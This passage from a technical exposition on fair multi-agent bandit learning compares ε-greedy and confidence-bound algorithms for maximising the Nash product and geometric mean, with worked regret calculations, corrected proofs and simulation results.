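The ε-greedy algorithm avoids this by spreading exploration over time. In round t, it explores with probability εₜ by pulling the next arm in a fixed rotation. Otherwise, it recomputes μ̂ from all the rewards so far and uses the policy with the largest estimated product.

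The exploration rate has to fall over time, but not too quickly. A constant rate of 1% could keep losing 0.01 per round forever, while a rate that falls too fast leaves the estimates inaccurate. By round t, the learner has explored at least about tεₜ times, so each arm has had at least tεₜ/K pulls. The expected loss in round t is therefore at most about

εₜ + 2N√(2K log(NKt)/(tεₜ)).

The two terms balance when εₜ is of order N^(2/3) K^(1/3) t^(−1/3), again up to a logarithmic factor. Summing the losses over T rounds gives regret of order N^(2/3) K^(1/3) T^(2/3), as for Explore-First. The schedule depends only on the current round, so the guarantee holds whenever the process stops. For the second bound, εₜ is of order N^(1/3) K^(2/3) t^(−1/3), ignoring logarithms, so the algorithm explores less when there are many more agents than arms.

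The proof is harder than for Explore-First because the number of pulls of each arm is now random. To deal with this, the proof of the first bound uses Slivkins's device of writing each arm's rewards on a tape beforehand. For the second bound, Hossain and colleagues apply McDiarmid's inequality to every possible combination of pull counts and combine the results.

With three agents, three arms and a constant of 1, the formula for εₜ gives an exploration probability above 1 for roughly the first 200 rounds, so the learner only explores during that time. The exploration rate then falls to about 63% at round 1,000 and 8% at round 1,000,000.

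Both algorithms fix their exploration schedule without looking at the rewards, which Slivkins calls a big flaw. An arm that has given every agent nothing in a thousand pulls still gets its full share of exploration. *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) states that such schedules can't improve on regret of order T^(2/3), even with one agent. Algorithms that use confidence bounds to guide exploration achieve regret of order √T.

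### What it costs to play one arm for certain

Exploration has a further cost when the objective is the Nash product. Suppose there are two agents and two arms, and each agent gets 1 from its own arm and 0 from the other. The best policy pulls each arm half the time:

| Policy of the round | Nash product | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| First arm for certain | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second arm for certain | 0 | 0.25 |
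| Each arm with probability 1/2 | 0.25 | 0 |

In every exploration round, Explore-First and ε-greedy play one arm for certain, so the round scores 0. If the learner explores for 200 rounds, it gets 100 observations of each arm and incurs a regret of 50. The even policy would also give about 100 observations of each arm over those 200 rounds, with no regret.

The agents might not notice the difference, since each gets a total reward of about 100 either way. The regret is 50 only because the formula scores each round separately, which penalises taking turns.

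A learner could reduce this regret by including exploration in its policy. In every round, it could play a mixture with weight 1 − ε on p̂ and weight ε on the even policy, instead of tossing a coin and then playing one arm for certain. In the example, this mixture has no regret once p̂ is the even policy.

But the same change can greatly increase regret when some arm is bad for everyone. Suppose ten agents get nothing from an arm that the learner has to pull in 10% of the rounds. Pulling it for certain in a tenth of the rounds reduces the average product by 10%. Pulling it with probability 0.1 in every round reduces each agent's expected utility by 10%, so the product falls by 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Each agent's expected total reward is the same in both cases, so regret in the product can be a misleading measure of how much exploration harms the agents.

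### When fair play explores by itself

In the example with two agents, a learner that has tried each arm once can use the even policy forever and keep getting data on both arms. More generally, if some agent gets a positive reward from only one arm, the best policy must pull that arm at least 1/N of the time, because it gives every agent at least 1/N of the most that agent could get. An arm with a fixed positive probability is pulled a number of times proportional to t, so the errors in its estimates shrink like 1/√t. With ε-greedy's scheduled exploration alone, they shrink only like 1/t^(1/3).

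As with one agent, a good arm may look bad at first and drop out of the policy. If we add a third arm to the example that gives each agent 1 with probability 0.8, independently, then always pulling it achieves a product of 0.64, the best possible. But both agents get 0 on its first pull with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. A learner that never explores then splits its rounds between the first two arms, gets no further data on the third, and loses 0.39 in every round. Over a million rounds, this adds about 15,600 to the expected regret.

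The conference has a less obvious version of this problem. Its best policy never uses long reviews, which is correct if experimenters get 0.3 from them. If they got more than about 0.43, the score of long reviews would exceed 3 and the best policy would include them. The learner needs many observations of long reviews to distinguish these cases reliably, but it gets none while following the fair policy.

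Research on one-agent bandits shows that greedy learners can do well when the data are varied enough. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (2017) considers a learner that sees some information about each person before choosing, such as a patient's medical history. The paper proves that a greedy learner can achieve the optimal rate if this information varies enough at random, and notes that exploration may be unethical in clinical trials. Its Greedy-First algorithm starts without exploring and uses the data to decide whether to begin. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) finds that, under similar conditions, the greedy algorithm almost matches the best possible rate, although it performs poorly on many other problems. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) suggests that it will be competitive over short periods, even though its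 guarantees are not optimal. These results do not cover learners that maximise the Nash product, but a fair lottery can produce varied data in a similar way.

Other fairness objectives also need forced exploration. The learner of Caiata and colleagues keeps a list for each agent of the arms that could still be that agent's favourite. If one arm is on every list, always pulling it gives a perfect score under their objective, so the learner might never test the others. It therefore pulls a random arm with probability t^(−(1−γ)), where γ is between 0 and 1. Setting γ = 2/3 gives the same t^(−1/3) as above. With a smaller γ, the learner explores less but can take much longer to identify the favourites. If an agent's best two arms differ by Δ, the bound on this time grows like (1/Δ²)^(1/γ). For Δ = 0.1, this term is 1,000 at γ = 2/3 and 1,000,000 at γ = 1/3, leaving out the bound's other factors.

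A learner could also follow the fair policy and force a pull only when an arm's number of pulls falls below a minimum such as t^(2/3). The proof of the first bound for ε-greedy requires a minimum number of pulls for each arm, but these can come from either exploration or exploitation. In the example with two agents, the even policy gives each arm about t/2 pulls, which exceeds t^(2/3) once t is above 8, so forced pulls would soon become rare. The conference would still have to return to long reviews from time to time, at a product of 0.027 instead of 0.153, because the minimum keeps rising even after the data have made clear that long reviews don't belong in the fair policy.

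## Confidence-bound algorithms: exploring through optimistic estimates

Explore-First and ε-greedy keep testing an arm even when the data clearly show it is poor. Confidence-bound algorithms use the data to decide how much more testing each arm needs. The learner optimistically assumes that every uncertain reward is as high as the data allow, then makes the choice that would be best under that assumption. If the assumption is correct, the learner gets a high reward; otherwise, the new observations lower the estimate, and the learner eventually stops making that choice.

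With one agent, the learner gives each arm an *upper confidence bound*, its average reward plus its confidence radius, and pulls the arm with the highest bound. The greedy learner described earlier abandoned the better of two arms after one unlucky pull. An optimistic learner would soon return to that arm, because its radius stays wide after a single pull while the other arm's radius keeps shrinking.

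If every true mean lies within its radius, then

best mean ≤ upper bound of the best arm ≤ upper bound of the chosen arm ≤ mean of the chosen arm + 2 × its radius.

So the regret in each round is at most twice the radius of the chosen arm. After n pulls, the radius is proportional to 1/√n, and 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n is at most 2√n. The total over K arms is largest when each arm gets T/K pulls, and is then at most 2√(KT). With one agent, no algorithm can improve on this regret guarantee by more than a logarithmic factor.

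### Adding a bonus to the estimated welfare

Hossain and colleagues extend this idea to policies. Their learner pulls each arm once, then chooses in each round the policy that maximises

F(p, μ̂) + α(p₁r₁ + … + p_K r_K).

Here rₖ is the radius of arm k, of order √(log(NKt)/nₖ) after nₖ pulls, and α sets the size of the bonus. The bonus is larger for policies that give more probability to arms the learner has rarely pulled.

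With α = N, the bonus covers the largest possible error in the estimated product. Each agent's estimated utility is off by at most p₁r₁ + … + p_K r_K, and the error in the product is at most the sum of the agents' errors. The chain of inequalities above then applies to policies, so the regret in each round is at most twice the bonus of the policy played. If the agents' rewards are independent, their errors partly cancel, and α can instead be of order √(NK), ignoring logarithms. This is smaller than N when there are more agents than arms.

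The two choices of α give published regret bounds of order NK√T and √N K^(3/2) √T, again ignoring logarithms. The learner doesn't need to know T in advance.

One step in the proof is wrong, but the √T rate still holds. The proof shows that a frequently used arm has been pulled at least √(T log(NKT)) times, which limits the error in its estimates to order T^(−1/4), but the next line uses T^(−1/2). With the correct exponent, this argument gives a bound of only T^(3/4). The one-agent calculation restores the √T rate. The learner draws arm k with probability pₖ, so the average radius under the policy equals the expected radius of the arm drawn, and these radii add up to order √(KT). Multiplying by α gives bounds of N√(KT) and K√(NT), which are lower than the published ones.

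### Why the bonus makes the policy hard to compute

Without the bonus, a computer can find the best policy efficiently because the logarithm of the product is concave. Adding a linear term to the product can destroy this property. In the example with ten agents and two arms, the product is p₁⁴(1 − p₁)⁶. Suppose the first arm's bonus exceeds the second's by 0.001. Leaving out the part of the bonus that is the same for every policy, the objective becomes

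p₁⁴(1 − p₁)⁶ + 0.001p₁.

This function has a peak of about 0.0016 at p₁ = 0.42, falls to about 0.0008 near p₁ = 0.78, and rises again to 0.001 at p₁ = 1. A search that starts near 1 and only moves uphill ends at the wrong policy. With many arms, there may be many such peaks.

Adding the bonus to the logarithm of the product instead would keep the objective concave, but the error bounds that determine α hold for the product, not its logarithm. Hossain and colleagues note that when the number of agents is fixed, known methods can approximate the maximum as closely as desired in polynomial time. They leave open how this approximation would affect regret and whether there is an efficient method that works for every number of agents.

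### Raising the table instead

Jones and colleagues avoid the problem by applying optimism to the entries of the table. After pulling each arm once, their learner repeats these steps:

1. For each agent i and arm k, compute the average reward μ̂ᵢₖ and a width wᵢₖ.
2. Set Uᵢₖ = μ̂ᵢₖ + wᵢₖ, or 1 if the sum is larger than 1.
3. Choose the policy p that maximises the Nash product F(p, U).
4. Draw an arm from p and record every agent's reward.

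The cap in step 2 is harmless because no true mean exceeds 1. Step 3 is efficient because the logarithm of F(p, U) is concave, as it is for any table of rewards.

The width is

wᵢₖ = √(12(1 − μ̂ᵢₖ)L / nₖ) + 12L / nₖ, where L = ln(4NKT/δ)

and δ is the tolerated probability of failure. To run without knowing T, the learner can replace L by ln(8NKt²/δ), which leaves the order of the regret bound unchanged.

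The factor 1 − μ̂ᵢₖ narrows the interval as the average approaches 1. A reward that never exceeds 1 can average 0.99 only if it is nearly always close to 1, so its average settles quickly. With L = 20 and 100,000 pulls, the width is about 0.037 for an average of 0.5 and 0.007 for an average of 0.99. High averages matter most when there are many agents, because the product is tiny unless almost everyone's utility is close to 1. If 80 agents each get 0.9, the product is about 0.0002.

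### Two rounds with two agents

With realistic constants, the widths take thousands of rounds to shrink. To show the steps in a small example, replace 12L by 1, so that the width is √((1 − μ̂)/n) + 1/n. Suppose that after 14 rounds the learner has these averages and upper bounds:

| | Arm 1, 9 pulls | Arm 2, 5 pulls |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | average 0.89, bound 1 | average 0, bound 0.65 |
| Agent 2 | average 0, bound 0.44 | average 0.80, bound 1 |

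For agent 1 and arm 1, the sum is 0.89 + 0.11 + 0.11 = 1.11, which the learner caps at 1.

*Round 15.* Using the averages alone, the learner would choose each arm half the time. Using the upper bounds, it maximises

(p₁ + 0.65p₂)(0.44p₁ + p₂).

Always choosing arm 2 scores 0.65, the highest possible, while an equal split scores 0.59. Arm 2 scores well because agent 1 might still get a fair amount from it, so the learner pulls it with certainty. Suppose agent 1 then gets 0 and agent 2 gets 1.

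In round 16, arm 2 has six pulls, and agent 1's upper bound for it falls to 0.57, while agent 2's stays at 1. The best policy is now to choose arm 1 with probability 0.22 and arm 2 with probability 0.78, which scores 0.59, compared with 0.57 for always choosing arm 2. If agent 1 had received 1 in round 15, its bound for arm 2 would have risen to 0.71, and the learner would have pulled arm 2 with certainty again.

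For a million rounds and δ = 0.05, the actual value of 12L is about 235. To get the same widths as in the table above, a learner would need 235 times as many pulls, which is 2,115 of arm 1 and 1,175 of arm 2. If an arm has given an agent nothing, the learner must pull it more than 600 times before that agent's upper bound falls below 1.

The same mechanism determines when the conference stops testing long reviews. If the conference knew the other two columns exactly, it would permanently drop long reviews once their upper bounds were all within about 0.04 of the true means.

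### Why the errors stay small

Suppose every true mean is at most its upper bound, which holds with high probability. Raising entries of the table can't lower the product, so F(p*, μ) ≤ F(p*, U). The learner's policy p is the best one for U, so F(p*, U) ≤ F(p, U). The regret of the round is therefore at most

F(p, U) − F(p, μ).

The lemma from the previous section bounds this difference by the sum of the N agents' errors. If each error were of order 1/√n, the sum would be of order N/√n. Jones and colleagues reduce the factor N to √N by considering how far the agents' utilities are from 1.

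Let gᵢ be agent i's shortfall under the optimistic table, which is 1 minus the agent's expected utility under p and U. Since 1 − g is never more than e^(−g),

F(p, U) = (1 − g₁) × … × (1 − g_N) ≤ e^(−(g₁ + … + g_N)).

There are two cases:

- *The total shortfall is at least 2 ln T.* The optimistic product is then at most 1/T². Even if this happened in every round, the total regret would be at most 1/T.
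- *The total shortfall is below 2 ln T.* Most agents are then close to 1, where the widths are small.

In the second case, take a policy that always uses one arm with n pulls, and ignore for now the difference between averages and upper bounds. The first parts of the N widths add up to a multiple of

√(1 − μ̂₁)/√n + … + √(1 − μ̂_N)/√n.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds this by √(N × total shortfall)/√n, which is at most √(2N ln T)/√n. Summing this bound over all pulls of all arms gives a regret of order √(NKT), ignoring logarithms. The second part of each agent's width is proportional to 1/n. Its sum over an arm's pulls grows only logarithmically, so these parts add a term of order NK, again ignoring logarithms.

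The full proof must also account for the averages being lower than the upper bounds. The gap is at most the width, so the sum of the widths appears on both sides of the inequality. Its factor on one side is small enough that we can subtract that term from both sides.

Jones and colleagues separate the two cases differently in their proof for this algorithm, by grouping agents according to whether their shortfall is at least 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. They show that if any group is too large, the product is negligible. Otherwise, the total shortfall is at most 1 + 6 ln T log₂ N. The exponential inequality, which comes from their proof for another algorithm, gives a tighter bound. For 80 agents and 500,000 rounds, it limits the total to 26 in the second case. The grouping argument gives a limit of about 500, which is no restriction because the total can't exceed 80 anyway.

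The proof bounds each entry of the table separately, so it doesn't require different agents' rewards to be independent. For example, it would still hold if a shortage of referees hurt every research community at once.

### The bounds compared

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the efficient algorithm has regret of order √(NKT) + NK with probability at least 1 − δ. Jones and colleagues give a second algorithm, with regret of order √(KT) + N²K. It first pulls each arm about N² times. It then adds a bonus to the estimated product, so it has no known efficient implementation either.

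This second algorithm removes N from the term that grows with T. Once the initial pulls have made all the errors small, the error in the product depends mainly on the sum of the agents' errors. If agents' rewards are independent, positive and negative errors partly cancel in this sum. The learner considers only policies with a small estimated total shortfall. If no such policy exists, the best product is negligible, and the learner pulls an arm at random.

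No algorithm can guarantee regret below order √(KT), because this bound already holds for the one-agent problem, which is a special case. The standard one-agent proof assumes that past rewards determine the next arm, whereas here the learner may choose a lottery over arms. The lottery can't be replaced with a fixed choice, because the arm drawn determines what the learner observes. But Hossain and colleagues found that the proof uses only the probability of pulling each arm, and that its calculations still hold when part of that probability comes from the learner's lottery.

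The table shows the formulas at T = 500,000, without constants or logarithms. The bonus rule has the repaired bounds:

| | N = 4, K = 2 | N = 20, K = 4 | N = 80, K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore-First, the smaller of its two bounds | 15,900 | 43,100 | 108,600 |
| Bonus rule, the smaller of N√(KT) and K√(NT) | 2,800 | 12,600 | 50,600 |
| Raised table, √(NKT) + NK | 2,000 | 6,400 | 18,500 |
| Second algorithm, √(KT) + N²K | 1,000 | 3,000 | 53,200 |
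| Lower bound, √(KT) | 1,000 | 1,400 | 2,000 |

The table omits very large factors for the second algorithm, which has the best entries in the first two columns. Its initial phase lasts 180N²K ln(6NKT/δ) ln T rounds. With four agents, two arms and δ = 0.05, that is about 1.5 million rounds, three times as long as the whole run. The algorithm does show that the leading term need not grow with N, but it remains unclear whether an efficient algorithm can achieve this.

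### The experiment

Jones and colleagues compared their efficient algorithm with the bonus rule in simulations of three sizes. They drew each mean reward as 1 minus an exponential random number with average 0.04, so most means were above 0.9, and raised very low values to 0.1. Each reward was 1 or 0. Total regret after 500,000 rounds was:

| | Raised table | Bonus rule | Best Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
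| N = 4, K = 2 | 1,806 | 1,832 | 0.943 |
| N = 20, K = 4 | 15,322 | 21,655 | 0.635 |
| N = 80, K = 8 | 9,966 | 12,874 | 0.081 |

The regret for 80 agents looks smaller than for 20 only because there is less welfare to lose. Dividing by the number of rounds and by the best product gives the share of achievable welfare that each algorithm lost:

| | Raised table | Bonus rule |
|---|---|---|
| N = 4, K = 2 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
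| N = 20, K = 4 | 4.8% | 6.8% |
| N = 80, K = 8 | 25% | 32% |

The two algorithms perform almost equally well with four agents. With 80 agents, both are still far from the best policy after half a million rounds. For comparison, choosing all eight arms equally often would give a product of roughly 0.96⁸⁰ = 0.038, a loss of about 53%.

Jones and colleagues also report regret after 200,000 rounds, which shows how fast each algorithm was still improving. With 80 agents, the raised table lost 28% of the achievable welfare in the first 200,000 rounds and 22% in the remaining 300,000. The bonus rule lost 32% in both periods, so it had hardly improved, probably because its bonus is so large. After 500,000 rounds, an arm with an average number of pulls still has a bonus of about 1.1, while the best product is 0.081. The rule's choices therefore depend more on how often it has pulled each arm than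 on welfare.

With the raised table, every policy has an optimistic product of 1 until some upper bound falls below 1, and during this phase the learner chooses all arms equally often. With four agents, the phase lasted about 7,500 rounds, and the bonus rule stayed ahead until about round 25,000. The phase is long because the means are high. An average of 0.96 has an upper bound of 1 until the margin added to it falls below 0.04, which takes several thousand pulls per arm with the constants used here.

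The comparison depends on tuning. The researchers searched for the best constants and multiplied the widths by 0.5 and the bonus by 0.8, so the proofs do not cover the versions they tested. They used α = N for the bonus rule after the other choice did worse in every test. They also let the search for the bonus rule's policy run longer, but its regret curves remained unstable, so some of its loss may come from failing to find the best policy. The number of simulated tables is also unclear, because it is five for each size in the text but ten in the caption of the results table.

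The simulations also leave out strong disagreements between agents. Nearly all means are above 0.9, so no agent does badly under any policy, unlike in the example with ten agents and two arms.

### Can regret grow only logarithmically?

With one agent and fixed arms, an optimistic learner's regret grows only like log T, because the learner stops choosing an arm that is worse than the best by Δ after about 8 log T/Δ² pulls. Hossain and colleagues could not prove a similar bound for the Nash product and called finding one a major open problem. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have solved it, or to have improved on the regret bound of √(NKT) + NK with an efficient algorithm.

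The one-agent argument relies on having finitely many arms, with a gap between the best and the second best. But policies form a continuum, so there are always other policies almost as good as p*. The same difficulty arises in *Preference-centric Bandits* (2025), which studies a different problem where the best choice can also be a mixture of arms. The paper splits regret into the loss from selecting the wrong arms and the loss from misestimating the mixing probabilities.

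Logarithmic regret for the Nash product is still plausible. Suppose the best policy uses every arm, and the product falls off smoothly on all sides of it. The slope is zero at the maximum, so an error of size ε in the probabilities lowers the product by only about ε². After t rounds the errors are of order 1/√t, so the loss is of order 1/t per round and log T in total. Arms outside the best policy make logarithmic regret harder to achieve, especially if they almost belong in it, like long reviews in the conference example.

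Algorithms achieve logarithmic or nearly logarithmic regret on some related problems. *Near-Optimal Privacy-Preserving Learning for Max-Min Fair Multi-Agent Bandits* (2023) assigns each agent its own arm and maximises the worst-off agent's expected reward, with regret only slightly above order log T. Because the number of assignments is finite, the best can be separated from the next best by a gap. Zhang and colleagues prove logarithmic regret for the geometric mean when the learner sees every arm's rewards and, in each round, at least one agent is indifferent between the arms. For Nash regret, where each round serves a different person, *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (2026) lists a logarithmic bound as an open question.

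Other recent work extends confidence-bound methods to new settings. In *Fair Algorithms with Probing for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) let a dispatcher check demand in a few city zones before assigning drivers to them. Each check reveals current rewards but reduces that round's welfare. *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (2026) gives near-optimal regret guarantees for a broad class of welfare functions when a learner allocates resources among a population.

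*Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits* applies the bonus rule to agents who each pull their own arms and share estimates over an unreliable network. Its regret bound is of order T^(3/4). The paper calls this rate unavoidable in this setting because of a sum of policy probabilities divided by the square roots of an agent's own pull counts. But the one-agent calculation shows that the expected sum is at most of order √(KT), so this reason does not rule out a √T rate.

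## Why the geometric mean is harder to learn than the product

The Nash product and the Nash geometric mean have the same best policy p*, so one might expect them to be equally easy to learn. However, Zhang and colleagues prove that with the geometric mean, the best regret any learner can guarantee is of order T^((N−1)/N), instead of √T. For a million rounds, without constants, logarithms or the number of arms, this means:

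| Agents | Product | Geometric mean | Geometric mean, per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 251,000 | 0.25 |

Write G(p, μ) for the geometric mean, which is the N-th root of F(p, μ). *Geometric regret* is the loss in G added up over the rounds, and *product regret* is the loss in F. (Nash regret is something else, because there each round serves a different person.)

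### The drop near zero

Suppose three of four agents have a utility of 1, and the utility of the fourth falls from 0.0001 to 0. The product falls by only 0.0001, but the geometric mean falls by 0.1, because the fourth root of 0.0001 is 0.1. With N agents, the slope of the geometric mean G with respect to agent i's utility uᵢ is G/(Nuᵢ), which grows without limit as uᵢ approaches zero.

This steepness accounts for the slower rate. If an arm gives an agent a reward of 1 with small probability x and 0 otherwise, the learner needs about 1/x pulls to see a reward, so over T rounds it can't tell a utility of about 1/T from zero. If the other N − 1 agents each have a utility of 1, that difference changes the geometric mean by (1/T)^(1/N) per round, or T^((N−1)/N) over the whole run. It changes the product by only 1/T per round, or 1 over the whole run.

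Most other p-means are less sensitive to the same drop from 0.0001 to 0:

| Exponent r | Loss in welfare |
|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 0.000025 |
| 0.5 | 0.0038 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0.1 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0.0004 |
| towards −∞ (minimum) | 0.0001 |

For negative exponents, the slope never exceeds N^(1/|r|), which is N for the harmonic mean. A rule that gives more weight to the worst-off agents can therefore be easier to learn than the geometric mean. *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* (2022) reports a similar pattern in welfare estimates for simulated games. The estimates were accurate for exponents above 1 and fairly accurate below −1, while the theory predicts large errors just below 0 and between 0 and 1.

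Power means with exponents above 1 violate the transfer principle for benefits, but they suit harms, where fairness calls for more weight on the largest values. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021) proves that if each person's estimated harm is within w of the truth, any such mean of the estimates is also within w of its true value.

### What a √T bound on the product implies

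A learner with low product regret also has a guarantee for the geometric mean. If a ≥ b ≥ 0, then

a^(1/N) − b^(1/N) ≤ (a − b)^(1/N),

so a round with product regret d has geometric regret of at most d^(1/N). For a given total product regret R, the sum of these roots is largest when the regret is the same in every round. The geometric regret is therefore at most T × (R/T)^(1/N). If R is √T, this equals

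T^(1 − 1/(2N)).

Jones and colleagues' algorithm can learn to maximise the geometric mean without modification, but its regret bound is weak. Over a million rounds, the bound is about 32,000 for two agents, 100,000 for three and 501,000 for ten.

The conversion is much better for tables in which the best geometric mean, G*, is not small. Factoring aᴺ − bᴺ shows that a − b ≤ (aᴺ − bᴺ)/a^(N−1), and therefore

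geometric regret ≤ product regret / (G*)^(N−1).

For the conference, G* is about 0.535, so the geometric regret is at most 3.5 times the product regret. For the ten agents and two arms, G* is 0.510 and the factor is 427. This factor can be very large, but it doesn't depend on T, so a learner with √T product regret also has geometric regret of order √T on any single table with a positive G*. The slower rate T^((N−1)/N) applies to guarantees that must cover all tables, including those whose best achievable welfare is smaller for larger T.

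### Intervals that narrow for small means

The algorithm of Zhang and colleagues raises the table, as Jones and colleagues do, but with different widths:

1. Pull each arm about 18 log(KT) times.
2. For each agent i and arm k, compute the average reward μ̂ᵢₖ and set Uᵢₖ = μ̂ᵢₖ + 4√(μ̂ᵢₖL/nₖ) + 8L/nₖ, where L = log(NKT²).
3. Choose the policy that maximises G(p, U), draw an arm, record the rewards, and return to step 2.

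Step 3 is no harder than before, because the policy that maximises G(p, U) also maximises F(p, U).

The interval widths are of *Bernstein type*, so they depend on how much the rewards vary. A reward between 0 and 1 with mean μ has a variance of at most μ(1 − μ), so its sample average is more reliable when μ is close to 0 or 1. Jones and colleagues use the factor 1 − μ̂ to get narrow intervals near 1, while Zhang and colleagues use the factor μ̂ to get them near 0, where the geometric mean is steep.

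With three agents, three arms and a million rounds, L is about 30 and the warm-up takes about 270 pulls per arm. After 100,000 pulls, the width is 0.051 for an average of 0.5, but only 0.005 for an average of 0.001 and 0.002 for an average of 0. When the average is 0, the width shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n. We can't expect it to shrink faster, because it takes about 1/x pulls to observe a reward that arrives with probability x.

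Hoeffding's inequality gives confidence intervals with width of order 1/√n, whatever the average is. With those intervals, Zhang and colleagues would get a rate of only T^(1 − 1/(2N)), the same as the conversion from product regret gives.

### Splitting the rounds at a threshold

As with the product, optimism limits the regret of a round to G(p, U) − G(p, μ). The proof chooses a threshold σ and separates the rounds in which some agent's true expected utility is at most σ from those in which every agent gets more. Let

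S = p₁/n₁ + … + p_K/n_K

for the policy and pull counts of the round. Over the whole run, S adds up to about K, ignoring logarithms.

*Some agent gets at most σ.* Because the intervals are narrow near zero, the optimistic utility of this agent is at most about 2σ plus a multiple of S. The other agents' optimistic utilities are at most a constant, so G(p, U) is at most of order σ^(1/N) + S^(1/N). The welfare in such a round is so low, even on the optimistic estimate, that the learner can't lose much. Over T rounds, the loss is at most of order

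Tσ^(1/N) + K^(1/N) T^((N−1)/N).

*Every agent gets more than σ.* The slope is now limited. Replacing one factor at a time, as in the lemma for the product, shows that the error in G is at most the sum of the errors in the roots uᵢ^(1/N). The utility of agent i is off by about √(uᵢS), and the slope of the root is uᵢ^(1/N − 1)/N. The error in the root is therefore about

uᵢ^(1/N − 1/2) √S / N.

The factor √uᵢ from the narrow intervals cancels part of the steepness. With at least two agents, this error is largest when uᵢ is close to σ, so all N agents together contribute at most σ^(1/N − 1/2)√S. Since √S adds up to at most about √(KT), the total over the run is of order

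σ^(1/N − 1/2) √(KT).

The last part of the widths, 8L/n, adds about Kσ^(1/N − 1). When σ = K/T, all these terms are of order K^(1/N) T^((N−1)/N).

The published bound, K^(2/N) T^((N−1)/N) + K, is weaker because Zhang and colleagues use K√T where √(KT) is enough. The smaller term follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the policy's average of √(μᵢₖ/nₖ) by √(uᵢS). With three agents and 1,000 arms, this reduces the factor that depends on K from 100 to 10. Zhang and colleagues leave the best possible dependence on K open, but their lower bound also contains K^(1/N), so this dependence can't be improved apart from logarithmic factors.

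### One useful arm among many

Zhang and colleagues use a case with only one non-indifferent agent to show that no algorithm can do better. The first N − 1 agents get 1 from every arm, while the last agent gets 1 with probability K/T from one arm and nothing from the others. If the learner pulls all arms equally often, it pulls the useful one T/K times. The last agent is then rewarded about once on average in the whole run, so few rounds are left by the time the learner has identified the arm.

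Suppose there are ten agents, ten arms and a million rounds. Nine agents get a utility of 1 from every arm, while the last gets an expected utility of 0.00001 from one arm and nothing from the others. Always pulling that one arm gives a geometric mean of 0.316, while pulling all arms equally often gives 0.251. Over a million rounds, the difference adds up to a geometric regret of 65,000. No learner can have a product regret above 10, because the best Nash product is only 0.00001 per round.

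The theorem requires N to be at least log K and T to be sufficiently large. The first condition allows up to seven arms with two agents, 20 with three and about 22,000 with ten. The bound is

(log K)³/N³ × K^(1/N) T^((N−1)/N),

up to a constant. The formal proof replaces the probability K/T with K/T × (log K/4N)^(2N). For ten agents and ten arms, the extra factor is so small that the last agent would expect a reward once in about 10³⁰ rounds, and the proof then guarantees a regret of only about 60.

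A more direct argument gives a much larger figure. If the useful arm is picked at random and rewards the last agent with probability 0.02K/T, any learner has at most a 2% chance of ever seeing that agent rewarded. Without such a reward, the learner has no information about which arm is useful, and no policy does better on average than choosing all arms equally often, which loses 0.044 per round. Allowing for the 2% of runs in which the learner sees a reward, its expected regret is still almost 40,000. The same reasoning works for any N and K, with a suitable number in place of 0.02.

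The useful arm gives a reward less often as T grows, so the table changes with T. The lower bound is therefore compatible with √T regret on each fixed table. The upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor that depends on N, and as of December 2026 no later paper seems to have closed this gap.

### Which regret is more informative

The product's better √T rate can mean little when there are many agents, because the product itself may be close to zero. If the best policy gives each of 20 agents 0.5, the product is about 0.000001. Any algorithm then has a product regret below 1 over a million rounds, even if it gives everyone nothing. With four arms, the √(NKT) bound of Jones and colleagues is about 8,900 over the same million rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an algorithm that always scores zero would not exceed the bound until about 10¹⁴ rounds.

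The size of the product regret also depends heavily on the units of utility. Zhang and colleagues point out that doubling the utility of all N agents doubles the geometric mean but multiplies the product by 2ᴺ, which is about a million for 20 agents. They consider the product an unnatural objective for this reason.

A more serious problem is that product regret can favour a learner that is worse for everyone. Suppose one learner gives each of ten agents 0.5 in every round. Another gives them all 0.9 in half the rounds and nothing in the rest, so each averages 0.45:

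| | Average utility | Average product | Average geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in every round | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 or 0 in alternate rounds | 0.45 | 0.174 | 0.45 |

The erratic learner has much lower product regret than the steady one. An erratic learner can't gain this advantage under the geometric mean, because the geometric mean is concave.

Percentage losses in the product can also mislead by making a small loss in the geometric mean look large. In the experiment with 80 agents, the better algorithm lost 25% of the achievable product. If it had lost that share in every round, the geometric mean would have fallen by only 0.4%.

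Geometric regret therefore seems the better measure of an algorithm's performance, but its worst-case guarantee is not much help with many agents. For 20 agents and a million rounds, T^((N−1)/N) is about 501,000, or 0.5 per round. If the best policy gives everyone 0.5, no algorithm can lose more than that. Researchers have not settled on one measure. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits* still uses the product, while *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* includes the geometric mean among its objectives.

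One can object that the worst case for the geometric mean depends on an agent with almost nothing to gain. In the original example with one useful arm, the last agent gets about ten rewards in a million rounds under the best policy and about one under the even policy. A regret of 65,000 seems out of proportion to a difference of about nine rewards.

Someone who accepts scale invariance can reply that the agent has lost 90% of the reward it could have had, and that the size of its rewards on the learner's scale is irrelevant. The nine rewards might be cures for a rare disease or clicks on an advertisement. If they are clicks, few designers would accept slower learning for everyone else to avoid the loss. Here the other agents are indifferent, so finding the useful arm does not reduce their rewards, but in most problems exploration for one agent affects the rest.

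### A floor on utilities

The difficulty largely disappears if every mean reward is at least some positive number m. Setting σ = m in the proof removes the rounds in which an agent gets less than σ, and what remains is a regret of order

√(KT) / m^(1/2 − 1/N),

plus a term that grows only logarithmically with T. With ten agents and a floor of 0.1, the denominator increases √(KT) by a factor of 2.5. For ten arms and a million rounds, the bound falls from about 316,000 to 7,900, again without constants and logarithms.

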